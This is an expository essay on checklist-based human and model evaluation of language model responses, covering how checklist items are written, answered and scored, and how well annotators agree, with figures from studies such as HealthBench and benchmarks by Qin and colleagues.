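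HealthBench has 34 consensus items, and at least one applies to 3,671 of its 5,000 conversations. These items are easier to defend than one physician's opinion because multiple physicians agreed on them. But an item written for many conversations can't specify the dose that one patient needs, so HealthBench still relies on physicians to write the other items for each conversation.

Another check is to have experts write responses and see how many checklist items those responses meet. Zheng and colleagues asked physicians to answer 285 of their cases and had other physicians judge the answers, which met an average of only 10.2 of the 30 items. They had already removed cases on which three language models together scored above 50%, so the remaining checklists were unusually demanding. Even so, if competent doctors routinely leave out an item, the checklist's author should reconsider whether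 it is a requirement or an optional extra.

### When people write independently

*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) provides rare data on how much checklists for the same question differ before anyone reconciles them. Three annotators with experience grading business-school work wrote separate checklists for the same ten questions. They had the case and the instructor's solution but hadn't yet seen the model's response. Their lists averaged 10.7 items, and two lists for the same question differed in length by 3.6 items on average.

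Each annotator then used their own list to grade the same response. In 14 of the 30 pairs of scores, the two scores were within ten percentage points of each other. The three annotators' scores for one response ranged from 0% to 100%.

The difference in length doesn't show how much the lists differed in substance. One annotator may split a requirement that another keeps whole, and two lists of ten items may have nothing in common. The scores are also hard to interpret because no annotator applied anyone else's list, so some of the gap may come from how strictly each person answered. If every annotator had applied all three lists, Patel and colleagues could have separated the effect of who wrote a list from the effect of who applied it.

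Ten questions are too few to estimate how often such extremes occur. These checklist writers had more guidance than most because an instructor's solution set out what a good answer contains, so writers who have only a prompt may well differ more. A developer who plans to rely on one writer per prompt could ask a second person to write checklists for a sample of prompts, score the same responses with both checklists, and report how much the scores and the ranking of models change.

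### Human-written and model-written checklists

Language models can write checklists quickly, but their checklists may not be good enough. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 100 random pairs of responses from their collection. Two annotators chose the better response in each pair, once with a human-written checklist and once with one written by Google's Gemini. They were 92% accurate with the human lists and 61% accurate with Gemini's, when guessing would give about 50%. Gemini itself was 83% and 54% accurate with the same lists. Since both the annotators and Gemini did much worse with the model-written lists, the problem was mainly the lists.

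"Accurate" here means that the annotators chose the response people had preferred in the existing datasets that Zhang and colleagues took their pairs from. The researchers don't describe relabelling the pairs, so any mistakes or shared tastes in the original labels remain. The test therefore measured how well a checklist leads one group of people to the choices of another, which may favour checklists written by people. The people who wrote checklists could not tailor their items to the labels, though, because they wrote from the prompt without seeing the responses.

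The choice of pairs probably also favoured the human lists. Zhang and colleagues deliberately included many pairs in which the worse response was at least one and a half times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone. Model-written lists often contained superficial or unnecessary demands, such as a particular software library the user hadn't requested, and these are especially likely to favour the wrong response on such pairs. The gap would probably be smaller on an ordinary sample.

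More work also went into the human lists. Two people drafted each one, a senior reviewer merged the drafts, and the researchers tried the lists on responses from outside the collection. Gemini's lists had no comparable review. The test therefore compared a careful human process with a model's unedited output, and one person working in a hurry might not have reached 92% either. Nobody in the test chose without a checklist, so it can't show whether the human lists improved people's choices or Gemini's lists made them worse.

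Even with these reservations, a difference of 31 percentage points is hard to dismiss. Across seven model judges, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, Zhang and colleagues found that human-written lists raised accuracy by 22 to 28 points over lists the models wrote for themselves. Developers should review model-written checklists before using them. An expert could still save time by editing a model's draft, although these experiments didn't test that.

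### Before or after reading responses

Zhang and colleagues hid responses from the checklist writers so that no item would depend on what a particular response contained, and Patel and colleagues did the same. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) make the opposing argument in *Who Validates the Validators?*, having watched people revise their criteria as they read outputs. They gave nine practitioners who used language models in real products a tool for building automatic checks on a model's outputs. Participants could accept suggested criteria, write their own, or start by grading some outputs as good or bad.

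Participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helped them work out their criteria, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Even people who graded first kept refining their criteria as they read more outputs, and went back to change earlier grades. The researchers conclude that nobody can settle the criteria completely before judging outputs. A study of nine people doing one task with a tool built for revision can't establish so general a claim, but anyone who has graded a stack of essays will recognize the experience.

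Szymanski and colleagues also found drift when experts, lay users and models wrote criteria from the prompt and again after reading a model's output. Experts added criteria in response to errors, and lay users in response to gaps. This is the main benefit of reading outputs first, since few people can predict every way a response might go wrong. But the three groups' lists also became more alike, because all of them began to write about features of the output. They may have been learning in part, but they may also have been fitting their lists to whatever the model produced, in which case flaws in the output could become part of the standard.

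The hotel reviews show both effects. After reading Response A, an author might add the item about specific reasons, which most people who want hotel reviews would endorse. After reading Response B, which includes a helpful night porter, the same author might add "Does at least one review describe an act of kindness by the staff?" An excellent set of reviews about the garden and the food would fail that item, although the user never asked for kindness. The author can tell the two kinds of item apart by asking whether someone who had seen only the prompt would find each one justified.

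The best approach is to draft the checklist from the prompt, then try it on a small set of responses that won't be part of the evaluation. These should come from several models, good and bad, so that one model's habits don't shape the list. The writer can then add items for faults the draft missed, if the prompt justifies them, and rewrite any item that two readers interpret differently. After that, the list should stay fixed while annotators judge the responses in the evaluation.

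Annotators may still discover a serious fault that nobody foresaw, particularly when a new model fails in new ways. If the author adds an item for it, annotators must also answer that item for the earlier responses, or they will judge the later ones more strictly. Keeping a dated copy of each version lets a developer tell whether a model's score fell because its responses got worse or because the checklist changed.

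## How to answer a checklist and turn the answers into a score

Once the checklist items are fixed, the evaluation's designers have to decide how annotators will answer them and how to turn the answers into a score. These decisions can change which response wins, even if the checklist and the responses stay the same.

### One response at a time, or several

Qin and colleagues gave each crowd worker one instruction with responses from five systems, and the worker answered every question for all five. This saves rereading the instruction and helps the worker judge consistently. For example, a worker who decides that a semicolon doesn't end a sentence can apply that decision to all five responses. But a mediocre response may look acceptable after four bad ones, and with a checklist, workers are supposed to judge each response against a fixed standard. Researchers who show several responses together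 should at least shuffle them, so that the same system doesn't always follow the weakest one.

Annotators have little choice but to assess long responses one at a time, because they can't keep several in mind at once. In *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), annotators answered 3,695 items about 12 research reports, or roughly 300 per report.

Items that depend on each other should appear together. In the hotel checklist, the question of whether there is a summary should come just before the two questions about its length and content. If annotators also give an overall rating, they should give it first, as Qin and colleagues' experts did, so that the checklist doesn't influence the rating. The rating can still influence the checklist, because someone who has just given a response 5 out of 5 may be reluctant to answer No. Using different people for the two tasks avoids both problems.

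### Asking for evidence

Annotators can copy out the passage that supports each answer, which makes their work easier to check, but a single passage can usually prove only a Yes or only a No. For "Does a summary follow the reviews?", they can quote the summary to support a Yes, but have nothing to quote for a No. For "Is each review one sentence long?", one longer review proves a No, while a Yes would require quoting all ten reviews. It makes sense to ask for a quotation only when one passage is enough to prove the answer.

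A quotation doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. Qin and colleagues describe a prompt that asked for an eviction notice to a tenant named John Smith. One model just repeated the request. GPT-4, which was answering the checklist, marked the item about the tenant's name as met, and it could have quoted the name from the response as support. The correct answer was No because the response contained no notice.

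Huang and colleagues used a less laborious procedure. Two annotators labelled each item independently, and a third checked the relevant passages only where they disagreed. The first two agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.841, so the third had few cases to settle.

Other studies take a majority vote on each item. When a response must meet every item to pass, this can pass a response that most annotators would fail. Suppose there are two items and three annotators. One annotator answers Yes to both items, another only to the first, and the last only to the second. Each item gets two Yes votes out of three, so the response passes, although only one annotator thought it met both requirements.

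### Partly met, not applicable and cannot tell

Many responses meet part of a requirement. Huang and colleagues offered three labels:

- **Satisfied:** the report states or clearly paraphrases the required knowledge, including its essential qualifications.
- **Partially satisfied:** the report covers a substantive part but omits an essential detail or qualification.
- **Not satisfied:** the required knowledge is absent, even if the report mentions the general topic.

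They then scored "partially satisfied" as zero, partly because model judges matched the human labels better with two categories than with three. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average agreement score (macro-F1, where 1 is perfect) was 0.893 with two categories and 0.806 with three. Merging two labels removes some possible disagreements, so the higher score is weak evidence for discarding partial credit, and it doesn't show that a half-met requirement is worth nothing.

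The rule for counting "partly" can change scores a lot. If a response fully meets four of eight items and partly meets the other four, it scores 0.50 when "partly" counts as No, 0.75 with half credit, and 1.00 when "partly" counts as Yes. Qin and colleagues use the strict rule. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), which tested Google's AI-written search summaries on medical questions, allowed partial coverage to count as meeting an item. A score of 60% would therefore mean different things in the two studies. It is safest to collect and publish all three labels so that others can apply a different rule. If annotators often choose "partly" for one item, the item probably contains two requirements and needs splitting.

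A "Not applicable" option is useful when a general checklist covers varied tasks. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark of financial spreadsheets, has 93 items for every task and 36 that apply only to some. Its score leaves the inapplicable items out of the total, because counting them as No would penalise a spreadsheet for lacking something the task didn't require, and counting them as Yes would add unearned points.

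Whether a checklist item applies should depend on the task, not on the response. Otherwise, an evaluator could skip an item about whether the dose is correct because the response gives no dose. Qin and colleagues prevent this by requiring evaluators to answer No when the response lacks what the question asks about. For example, if a response has only one sentence, the answer to "Is the second sentence a compound sentence?" is No.

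"Cannot tell" is instead for questions that the annotator lacks the knowledge or evidence to answer. Qin and colleagues gave crowd workers an "unknown" option for gaps in their knowledge and let them search the internet first. Without such an option, annotators have to guess, and their guesses look like real judgments in the data.

This problem arose in *OCTAVE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), where people tested browser games that AI systems had written. The testers' labels were "indeterminate" for 66 of 307 items (21.5%). The share was 17.0% for items stated in the original request and 28.0% for hidden items about deeper behaviour, such as how the game handles unusual situations, which a tester may never reach in a short session.

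Li and colleagues dropped the 66 undecided items and found that the games met 183 of the remaining 241, or 75.9%. Counting every dropped item as a failure would have given 59.6%, and counting every one as a success would have given 81.1%. Reporting this range is more honest than reporting only 75.9%. It would be better still to have a second annotator with more time or expertise try the undecided items before anyone drops them.

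### Four ways to calculate a score

The simplest score is the share of items met:

**plain share = items met / items asked**

Qin and colleagues call their version the decomposed requirements following ratio. It is the number of items met across all prompts divided by the total number of items. On the hotel prompt alone, Response A scores 8/8 = 1.00 and Response B scores 6/8 = 0.75.

A weighted score gives some items more points than others, and can subtract points for faults. HealthBench uses this rule:

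**weighted score = points from all items met, including penalties / total positive points available**

About 30% of the HealthBench items that Agnoli and colleagues used describe content to avoid. One item awards 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and another subtracts 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose. Marking the warfarin item "Met" means that the response contains the fault, so a Yes lowers the score. Annotators need a clear warning about this, especially if they have just answered ten items on which a Yes raised the score.

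The denominator excludes penalties, so a response that earns every positive point and has no faults scores 1. A response with enough faults can score below zero, and researchers should say whether they leave such scores negative or raise them to zero.

The same formula can handle partial credit. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) scores each item from 0 to 4. In its example, a 10-point item with a score of 4 and a 5-point item with a score of 2 together earn 50 of 60 possible units. A 30-unit penalty reduces the result to 20/60, or 33%.

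A single total can hide the difference between saying too little and saying something dangerous. Agnoli and colleagues used a model to apply the physicians' items to Google's summaries, which earned 38.2% of the available points. They therefore also examined separately the questions for which physicians had anticipated a specific inaccurate or harmful claim. The summaries made such a claim in 22.2% of those cases.

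A threshold gives no credit to a response that meets too few items. Zheng and colleagues set theirs at 10 of the 30 items for each medical case:

**threshold score = max(0, items met − 9) / 21**

A response that meets nine items scores 0, one that meets ten scores 1/21, or about 5%, and one that meets all 30 scores 100%. Zheng and colleagues chose ten as the cut-off because answers written by physicians met 10.2 items on average. But the median was nine, so at least half of the physicians' answers would have scored 0. Of the 11 models' responses, 2,608, or about 9.5%, scored 0 despite meeting eight or nine items.

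The models' plain shares ranged from 39.6% to 52.1%, and their threshold scores from 17.8% to 32.9%. Zheng and colleagues take this gap as a sign that many responses meet scattered items without reaching the threshold. But much of the gap comes from the formula, which subtracts nine items even from responses that reach the threshold. GPT-5.2's plain share of 52.1% is about 15.6 items per case. A model that met that many items on every case would always reach the threshold but score only 31.6%, slightly less than GPT-5.2's actual 32.9%.

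The fourth kind of rule makes one or more items compulsory. Li and colleagues gave a game zero on all ten of its items if the game was missing or a model judge concluded from the code that it couldn't run. This happened to 19.9% of the games. Such a rule makes sense when failing one requirement makes the others irrelevant, but more than one annotator should check the compulsory item because a wrong answer on it can reduce the whole score to zero.

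### When the rule decides the winner

Suppose a user describes sudden chest pain, and the checklist has four items:

| Item | Points | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it tell the user to call an ambulance? | 10 | Yes | No |
| Does it list possible causes? | 3 | No | Yes |
| Does it ask how long the pain has lasted? | 3 | No | Yes |
| Does it avoid unexplained medical terms? | 3 | No | Yes |

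Now suppose that Response A also presents one diagnosis as certain, and that some versions of the checklist subtract 4 points for this. The same answers then give these results:

| Rule | Response A | Response B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain share of the four items | 0.25 | 0.75 | B |
| Weighted score, no penalty | 10/19 = 0.53 | 9/19 = 0.47 | A |
| Weighted score with the penalty | 6/19 = 0.32 | 9/19 = 0.47 | B |
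| Weighted score with the penalty, ambulance item compulsory | 0.32 | 0 | A |
| Every item compulsory | 0 | 0 | Tie |

Most people would want Response A to win because leaving out the ambulance advice could be fatal. Response A does win on the weighted score without a penalty, but by only one point out of 19. If the author had given the ambulance item 8 points instead of 10, Response B would have won by 9/17 to 8/17. If no amount of good explanation can make up for leaving out the ambulance advice, the author should make the item compulsory instead of relying on its weight.

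*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) proposes a way to find this problem before anyone scores a response. The checklist's author calculates the score a response would get if it failed one essential item and met all the others. Here, a response that omits only the ambulance advice scores 75% under the plain share and 47% under the weighted share. If the author thinks either score is too high, they can change the scoring rule.

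*FinFIRST* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case in which the winner seems to depend on the scoring rule. Finance experts wrote 701 checklist items for 123 research questions, and a model judge applied them.

| Rule | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Plain share | 87.59% | 85.45% |
| Weighted score | 87.61% | 85.92% |
| Questions with every item met | 69.11% | 71.54% |

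Claude's lead on the weighted score comes from how the researchers treated missing outputs. GPT produced no usable output for six questions and Claude for one, and the researchers counted all the items on those questions as failures. Each question carries 100 points, so it is easy to recalculate the weighted score without them. GPT then scores about 90.3% and Claude 88.3%, which puts GPT ahead on the weighted score as well as on how often it got everything right. A customer who needs an answer would count missing outputs as failures, while a researcher who thinks a technical fault caused them might exclude them.

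### Whether weights are worth the trouble

Weights can change the winner only when each response meets an item that the other misses. If Response A meets everything that Response B meets and more, it wins under any set of positive weights. Weights matter most for checklists that mix essential requirements with minor ones.

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, give an extreme example of what can happen when all criteria have equal weight. A response that names the wrong city as the capital of France, but includes a heading and a friendly closing, scores higher than one that correctly names Paris.

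To weight the checklist items, the researchers had a model compare them two at a time and choose the more important one for the prompt. They showed each pair in both orders, counted a choice only if the model made it both times, and calculated the weights from all the comparisons. Across six collections of human and other preference labels, scoring with these weights identified the preferred response 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points more often than scoring with equal weights. The true benefit may be smaller, because the researchers chose two of the method's settings separately for each collection. Asking the model to assign all the weights at once helped less, and on two collections it did worse than equal weights.

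*From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the items and answers fixed, changed only how the answers were combined into a score, and found no consistent improvement from weighting. The two studies used different weighting methods, so they don't directly contradict each other, but even the more favourable one found only modest gains. A checklist author with limited time should probably fix bad items first, then give extra weight only to the few requirements that are clearly essential.

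### Turning scores into verdicts

Checklist scores and pairwise preferences are hard to compare directly because a score describes one response and a preference describes two. The usual solution is to turn each pair of scores into a verdict. The response with the higher score counts as better, and equal scores count as a tie. Qin and colleagues did this for every pair of models on each prompt. On the hotel prompt, Response A wins by 1.00 to 0.75, though an annotator who valued lively writing would choose Response B.

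Ties are common when checklists are short. Three equally weighted items allow only four possible scores, and capable models usually get the top one. Suppose two models each meet 90% of items and their failures are independent. The best models met about that share on the easier half of Qin and colleagues' benchmark in 2023. With three items per prompt, both responses would score 100% on 53% of prompts, and they would tie on 59% overall. With six items, these figures would fall to 28% and 42%.

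When both responses score 100%, one may still be much better, but no item on the checklist covers the difference. Responses can also tie below 100% despite having different faults. If one fails only the length requirement and the other fails only the factual one, they get the same score unless the items are weighted differently.

Very long checklists have the opposite problem, because one response can win by a single item out of 30, and one careless answer could change that verdict. Researchers can call a tie whenever the difference is below a set margin, such as two items. They should choose the margin before seeing how well the verdicts match people's preferences, or they may pick the one that makes the checklist look best.

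Yang, Pan and colleagues count a tie as half a correct answer when they compare verdicts with preferences. This is fair on average, but it can hide large differences. A checklist that ties on 60% of pairs and picks the preferred response in 90% of the rest scores 30% + 36% = 66%. A checklist that never ties and is right 66% of the time gets the same score. The first is much more reliable when it gives a verdict, so researchers should report the tie rate as well as the accuracy.

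### Combining scores from many prompts

Researchers can combine results across prompts by pooling all the checklist items and calculating the share met, or by scoring each prompt separately and averaging the scores. Suppose a model's responses meet all three items on one prompt and 15 of 30 on another. Pooling gives 18/33, or 55%, while averaging gives (100% + 50%)/2, or 75%. Pooling gives the second prompt ten times as much weight because its checklist is ten times as long.

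This affects the results in Qin and colleagues' benchmark. The easier half has 252 prompts and 690 items, and the harder half has 248 prompts and 1,560 items. When Qin and colleagues pool the items, 69% come from the harder half, although it has slightly fewer prompts.

| Model | Easier half | Harder half | All items pooled | Halves weighted by number of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 82.9% | 87.9% | 86.4% | 85.4% |
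| Llama 2 70B | 89.6% | 82.1% | 84.4% | 85.9% |

Claude leads when each item counts equally, and Llama leads when each half counts according to its number of prompts. The choice of weighting can therefore reverse a ranking, although the last column only approximates an average per prompt, because longer checklists still count more within each half.

Averaging per prompt is usually better for comparing models, since a user who sends a request with three requirements needs a good response as much as one who sends a request with thirty. It also stops an author from giving a prompt more influence by splitting its requirements into more items. Pooling is more useful for finding which kinds of requirement a model often misses, such as length limits or required formats. The choice makes no difference when every prompt has the same number of equally weighted items, as in the benchmarks by Zheng and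 colleagues and by Li and colleagues.

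## Whether annotators agree more with checklists

Annotators probably agree more when they answer a checklist than when they give an overall rating. It is much less certain that checklists produce more agreement than pairwise preferences, because few researchers have compared the two directly. Most studies compare checklists with ratings, compare ratings with preferences, or report agreement on checklist items alone.

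### Checklists and overall ratings

An early experiment by Qin and colleagues, published in 2024, gave checklists a clear advantage over ratings. Three specialists in language processing judged responses to 50 instructions from five models, including GPT-4 and the much weaker Alpaca-7B. They gave each response a rating from 1 to 5 and later answered its checklist. The researchers converted both kinds of score into verdicts for every pair of models. Five models make ten pairs, so each specialist's scores produced 500 verdicts per method. Fleiss' kappa for these verdicts was:

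| Instructions | Ratings | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Easier half (25) | 0.241 | 0.537 |
| Harder half (25) | 0.302 | 0.493 |
| All 50 | 0.284 | 0.532 |

Qin and colleagues say the advantage was clearest on the harder instructions, but their figures show a larger gain on the easier ones. Each half has only 25 instructions, so either pattern would be weak evidence that difficulty affects the advantage.

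Some of the improvement may come from familiarity, because the specialists always gave the ratings first and had already read every response by the time they reached the checklist. They also had less to disagree about with the checklist, which covered only what the instruction asked for, while the rating scale required them to consider accuracy and detail.

The experiment also did not compare checklists with preferences, because nobody asked the specialists which of two responses they preferred. Two responses can get equal ratings even when a rater clearly prefers one, as could be the case with the two hotel responses.

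If checklists do improve agreement, it is more likely because they split a broad judgment into parts and make every annotator consider each one than because they use a yes-or-no format. Khashabi, Stanovsky and colleagues (2021), in *GENIE: Toward Reproducible and Standardized Human Evaluation for Text Generation*, had crowd workers judge a model's answers to 360 questions, either with a single yes-or-no label or on a five-point scale. Three workers judged each answer, and the researchers repeated the exercise on three different days. The format had little effect on how much the model's score changed from day to day, and the five-point scale was, if anything, slightly more stable.

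### Overall ratings and preferences

If ratings produce about as much agreement as preferences, the result from Qin and colleagues is indirect evidence that checklists produce more agreement than preferences too. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) provides the best test of that assumption. In the study, 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course judged 720 prompts, each with two responses. At different times, they rated single responses from 1 to 5 and chose between the two responses, with the option of no preference. Two people judged each prompt, and the researchers turned the ratings into verdicts on each pair of responses.

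| | Verdicts from ratings | Direct preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators gave the same verdict | 54% | 59% |
| One had no preference, the other chose a response | 32% | 22% |
| They chose opposite responses | 14% | 19% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Annotators matched exactly more often when giving direct preferences than when using checklists, but they also contradicted each other more often. Weighted kappa, which penalises contradictions more heavily than ties, was almost equal for the two methods. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that preferences are easier or less ambiguous to annotate.

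The same annotator reached the same verdict in both formats only 60% of the time. The change of format may explain only part of this inconsistency, because people also contradict themselves when the format stays the same. Participants who repeated their comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* favoured the same response only 68.0% of the time overall. Format did seem to affect which prompts were difficult. Of the cases where two annotators disagreed badly in one format, only about a quarter also led to bad disagreement in the other.

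In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged the same paintings using both pairwise preferences and ratings. Preferences did better than ratings on all four measures in the study, including how closely the experts' rankings of the paintings matched. But each preference ranking combined many pairwise choices by one expert, which may have reduced the effect of some careless ones, and taste in paintings may not be a good guide to judgments of text.

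The formats appear to conflict much more in *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), but most of the conflicts involve ties. Ratings from 1 to 7 and direct preferences disagreed on 59.4% of the 500 pairs of responses. (The paper's introduction gives 58% for people, but according to its tables that is the figure for GPT-3.5.) One format produced a tie and the other a winner on 45.0% of all pairs, while the two favoured opposite responses on only 14.2%.

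Even the remaining conflict may have little to do with the format. Bansal and colleagues measured agreement among people who stated preferences by comparing a fourth annotator with the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. Agreement was 62.7%. With the same half credit, ratings and preferences agree 63.1% of the time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the first comes from comparing an individual with a majority. Still, switching formats seems to have caused about as much disagreement as switching annotators.

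The feedback format may still push results in a consistent direction. Bansal and colleagues built two systems that pick the best of 64 responses, one from preferences and one from ratings. When people judged the results by direct preference, the preference-based system raised the original model's win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and the ratings-based system raised it by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the gains were about 4 points for the preference-based system and 5 for the ratings-based one. Random disagreement alone probably wouldn't favour whichever system had learned from the format used to judge it.

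For text, annotators seem to agree at most slightly more on preferences than on ratings, while in the experiment by Qin and colleagues they agreed much more on checklists than on ratings. This gives some reason to expect more agreement on checklists than on preferences, but the evidence is weak because the two comparisons used different annotators, responses and versions of kappa.

### Checklists and preferences in the same study

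*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) used both methods to study how well models respond to people's emotions. Participants talked to a model about personal topics, then reviewed the conversation turn by turn. They answered yes-or-no questions about the model's behaviour from a set of 36. They also compared three versions of each reply in pairs: the original, a second attempt the model made after receiving the participant's preferences, and one the participant wrote.

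Participants answered each yes-or-no question twice, once for how the model had behaved and once for how they wanted it to behave. Eleven language models then predicted these answers and the pairwise choices. The most accurate model averaged 86.2% on answers about actual behavior and 82.7% on answers about desired behavior, but no model averaged more than 64.6% on the pairwise choices, where guessing would give about 50%. This suggests that an outsider can reproduce yes-or-no answers more easily than preferences. These results don't measure how often people agree with each other, and some questions may have been easy to predict because participants nearly always gave the same answer.

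The two tasks also differed in subject as well as format. Annotators could mostly observe how a model behaved, but their choice between two replies to a personal problem depended on what sort of comfort they liked. Two people could agree that a reply offered advice and still disagree about whether advice was welcome. To show that a checklist improves agreement about quality, Lubrano and colleagues would have had to collect both kinds of judgment on the same replies from several people, and convert the checklist answers into verdicts they could compare with the direct choices.

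Yang and colleagues, whose lawyers used both methods on the same legal tasks, come closer to that design.

### Agreement on items and on totals

Agreement on checklist items can be very high when the items concern facts. *BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested models on written questions from Brazilian university entrance exams. A language model broke each official answer into yes-or-no items. For example, for a question about ATP's role in muscle contraction, the items cover whether the response says that ATP provides energy, mentions the separation of the cross-bridges and names the proteins actin and myosin. Two reviewers each made 200 item judgments on responses from five models and agreed on 94.5% of them, with a kappa of 0.820.

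That is close to the 0.841 that Huang and colleagues found for items about the content of research reports. In both studies, the annotator mainly had to check whether a response contained a particular piece of knowledge. The 200 judgments from Brazil covered only 11 exam questions, so a few awkward questions could have changed the figure noticeably.

Items that call for more interpretation produce much less agreement. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) analysed checklists that trained raters had applied to 631 German students' written answers. The raters' task was much the same as judging a model's response. In economics, raters answered questions such as whether the student reached a clear conclusion, and also counted arguments and scored coherence. The researchers calculated Krippendorff's alpha for each item and for the total score.

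| Economics task | Range of alpha across items | Alpha for the total |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised nudges to save energy | 0.035–0.648 | 0.653 |
| Pilots' pay dispute | 0.248–0.639 | 0.674 |
| Choosing a site for a start-up | 0.203–0.579 | 0.579 |
| Business case for a wind park | 0.227–0.626 | 0.707 |

The ranges leave out a preliminary item on whether the student had made a serious attempt. On every task, raters agreed on the total at least as well as on any of the other items. They agreed least, with an alpha of 0.035, on whether the student's answer about energy reached a clear conclusion. One rater seems to have understood "conclusion" differently from the rest.

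In medicine, the items were more often about whether the student had named a particular diagnosis, symptom or treatment. Agreement on some of these was almost perfect, and higher than on the total. Of the 72 medical measures, 32 reached the level that Baumartz and colleagues call tentatively acceptable, compared with 5 of the 31 in economics. The five in economics were two totals and three of the preliminary items.

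Totals can agree better than items because some disagreements cancel out. A rater who is generous about conclusions and one who is generous about arguments may give the same student the same total. If one rater says Yes to only the first three of six items and the other to only the last three, their totals match even though they disagree on every item. The version of alpha the researchers used also treats a small difference between totals as a small disagreement, whereas any difference on a yes-or-no item is a full disagreement.

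A checklist's total score may therefore be reliable enough to grade a student even when the answers to individual items are too unreliable to identify the student's mistakes. This matters for language models because developers often choose checklists to diagnose mistakes. Publishing only the agreement on totals would hide the unreliability of the individual answers.

Converting scores into verdicts can also reduce agreement. Qin and colleagues also had crowd workers answer the checklists for their 50 instructions. The majority answer of three workers matched the experts' majority answer on 84% of the items. But when the researchers turned the scores into verdicts, the workers matched the experts on only 51.6% of pairs. On another 34.7%, one group had a tie where the other had a winner, and on 13.7% they favoured opposite responses. The instructions average about 4.5 items each, so a verdict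 depends on about nine answers on two responses, and one different answer can turn a tie into a win.

### Why physicians split over the same item

HealthBench provides far more data on checklist agreement than the other studies. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments that 186 physicians made using the benchmark's 34 consensus items. Each case consists of one item applied to one response. Two physicians judged most cases, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of all cases. Overall, 77.0% of the cases passed.

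To find out why, the researchers divided the variance in the labels, meaning how much they vary between "met" and "not met", into three parts:

| Source | Share of variance | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 15.8% | Responses meet some items more often than others |
| Physician | 2.4% | Some physicians are stricter than others |
| Residual | 81.8% | Everything else |

Physicians account for little of the variation, so a few harsh or lenient people aren't causing the splits. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians changed the split rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The item accounts for more, but this mostly reflects how hard each item is to meet. The item explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in the splits themselves.

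The residual includes real differences between responses as well as inconsistency in judgment, though Borgohain and Mariathas treat it only as inconsistency. Even if physicians had agreed on every case, some responses would have met an item that others failed, and the residual would have included that variation.

The rate at which two judges of the same case disagree gives a rough estimate of how much of the residual is disagreement. For labels of 0 and 1, the variance the judges don't share is half that rate, or about 0.11 here, which is about 62% of the total variance of 0.181. Subtracting the 2.4% due to strictness leaves about 60 of the residual's 81.8 percentage points as disagreement over particular cases. The remaining 22 or so are differences between responses that physicians agreed on.

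These 60 points could have several causes. Two physicians may interpret the same item differently when applying it to an unusual response, or one may notice a danger that the other misses. A physician's judgments may also vary from one day to the next. No physician judged the same case twice, so we can't separate these causes. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reread breast biopsies with abnormal but non-cancerous cells and repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. If HealthBench's physicians were similarly inconsistent, much of the disagreement would remain even with better annotators or clearer items.

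The wording of the items made a small difference. Physicians disagreed slightly more often on items that called for a value judgment than on factual ones, but a model that included wording and length explained only about 1.2% of the variation in disagreement. This result may understate the benefit of good wording, because HealthBench's consensus items were ones that several physicians had reviewed and kept. A comparison that included badly written items would probably show a larger effect.

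Missing information mattered more. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the prompts according to whether they involved uncertainty and of what kind:

| Type of prompt | Cases that split the physicians |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 28.0% |

Real medical uncertainty had no effect on agreement, probably because physicians know where the evidence is unsettled and can agree that a good response should say so. But if a user asks whether a painkiller is safe without mentioning age, pregnancy or other medicines, each physician has to imagine a patient. One may picture a healthy adult and accept a direct answer, while another pictures someone with kidney disease and wants follow-up questions first.

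The researchers found a similar pattern with a separate set of labels. Physicians split on 35.3% of cases when the prompt lacked enough context and 25.8% when it had enough. But different items may have applied to the two types of prompt, and this could account for part of either gap. The labels for uncertainty also explained only 3.4% of the variation in splits. Adding the missing facts to a prompt, or telling annotators what to assume, is an easy improvement, but it won't remove most of the disagreement. It would also be a mistake when the prompt is meant to test whether a model asks for the missing facts.

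### Why raw agreement misleads

HealthBench's physicians, who used a checklist, agreed on about 78% of cases. The experts who chose between research reports for Lv and colleagues agreed on 71.4% of judgments. These percentages alone don't show that the checklist produced more agreement.

Correcting for chance changes the conclusion, with agreement now slightly higher for the preferences than for the checklists. Since 77% of HealthBench cases passed, two physicians who answered at random at that rate would both say "met" in 0.77 × 0.77 = 59.3% of cases and both say "not met" in 0.23 × 0.23 = 5.3%. They would agree on 64.6% in total, which leaves a kappa of about 0.37. The experts' kappa for the preferences was 0.43.

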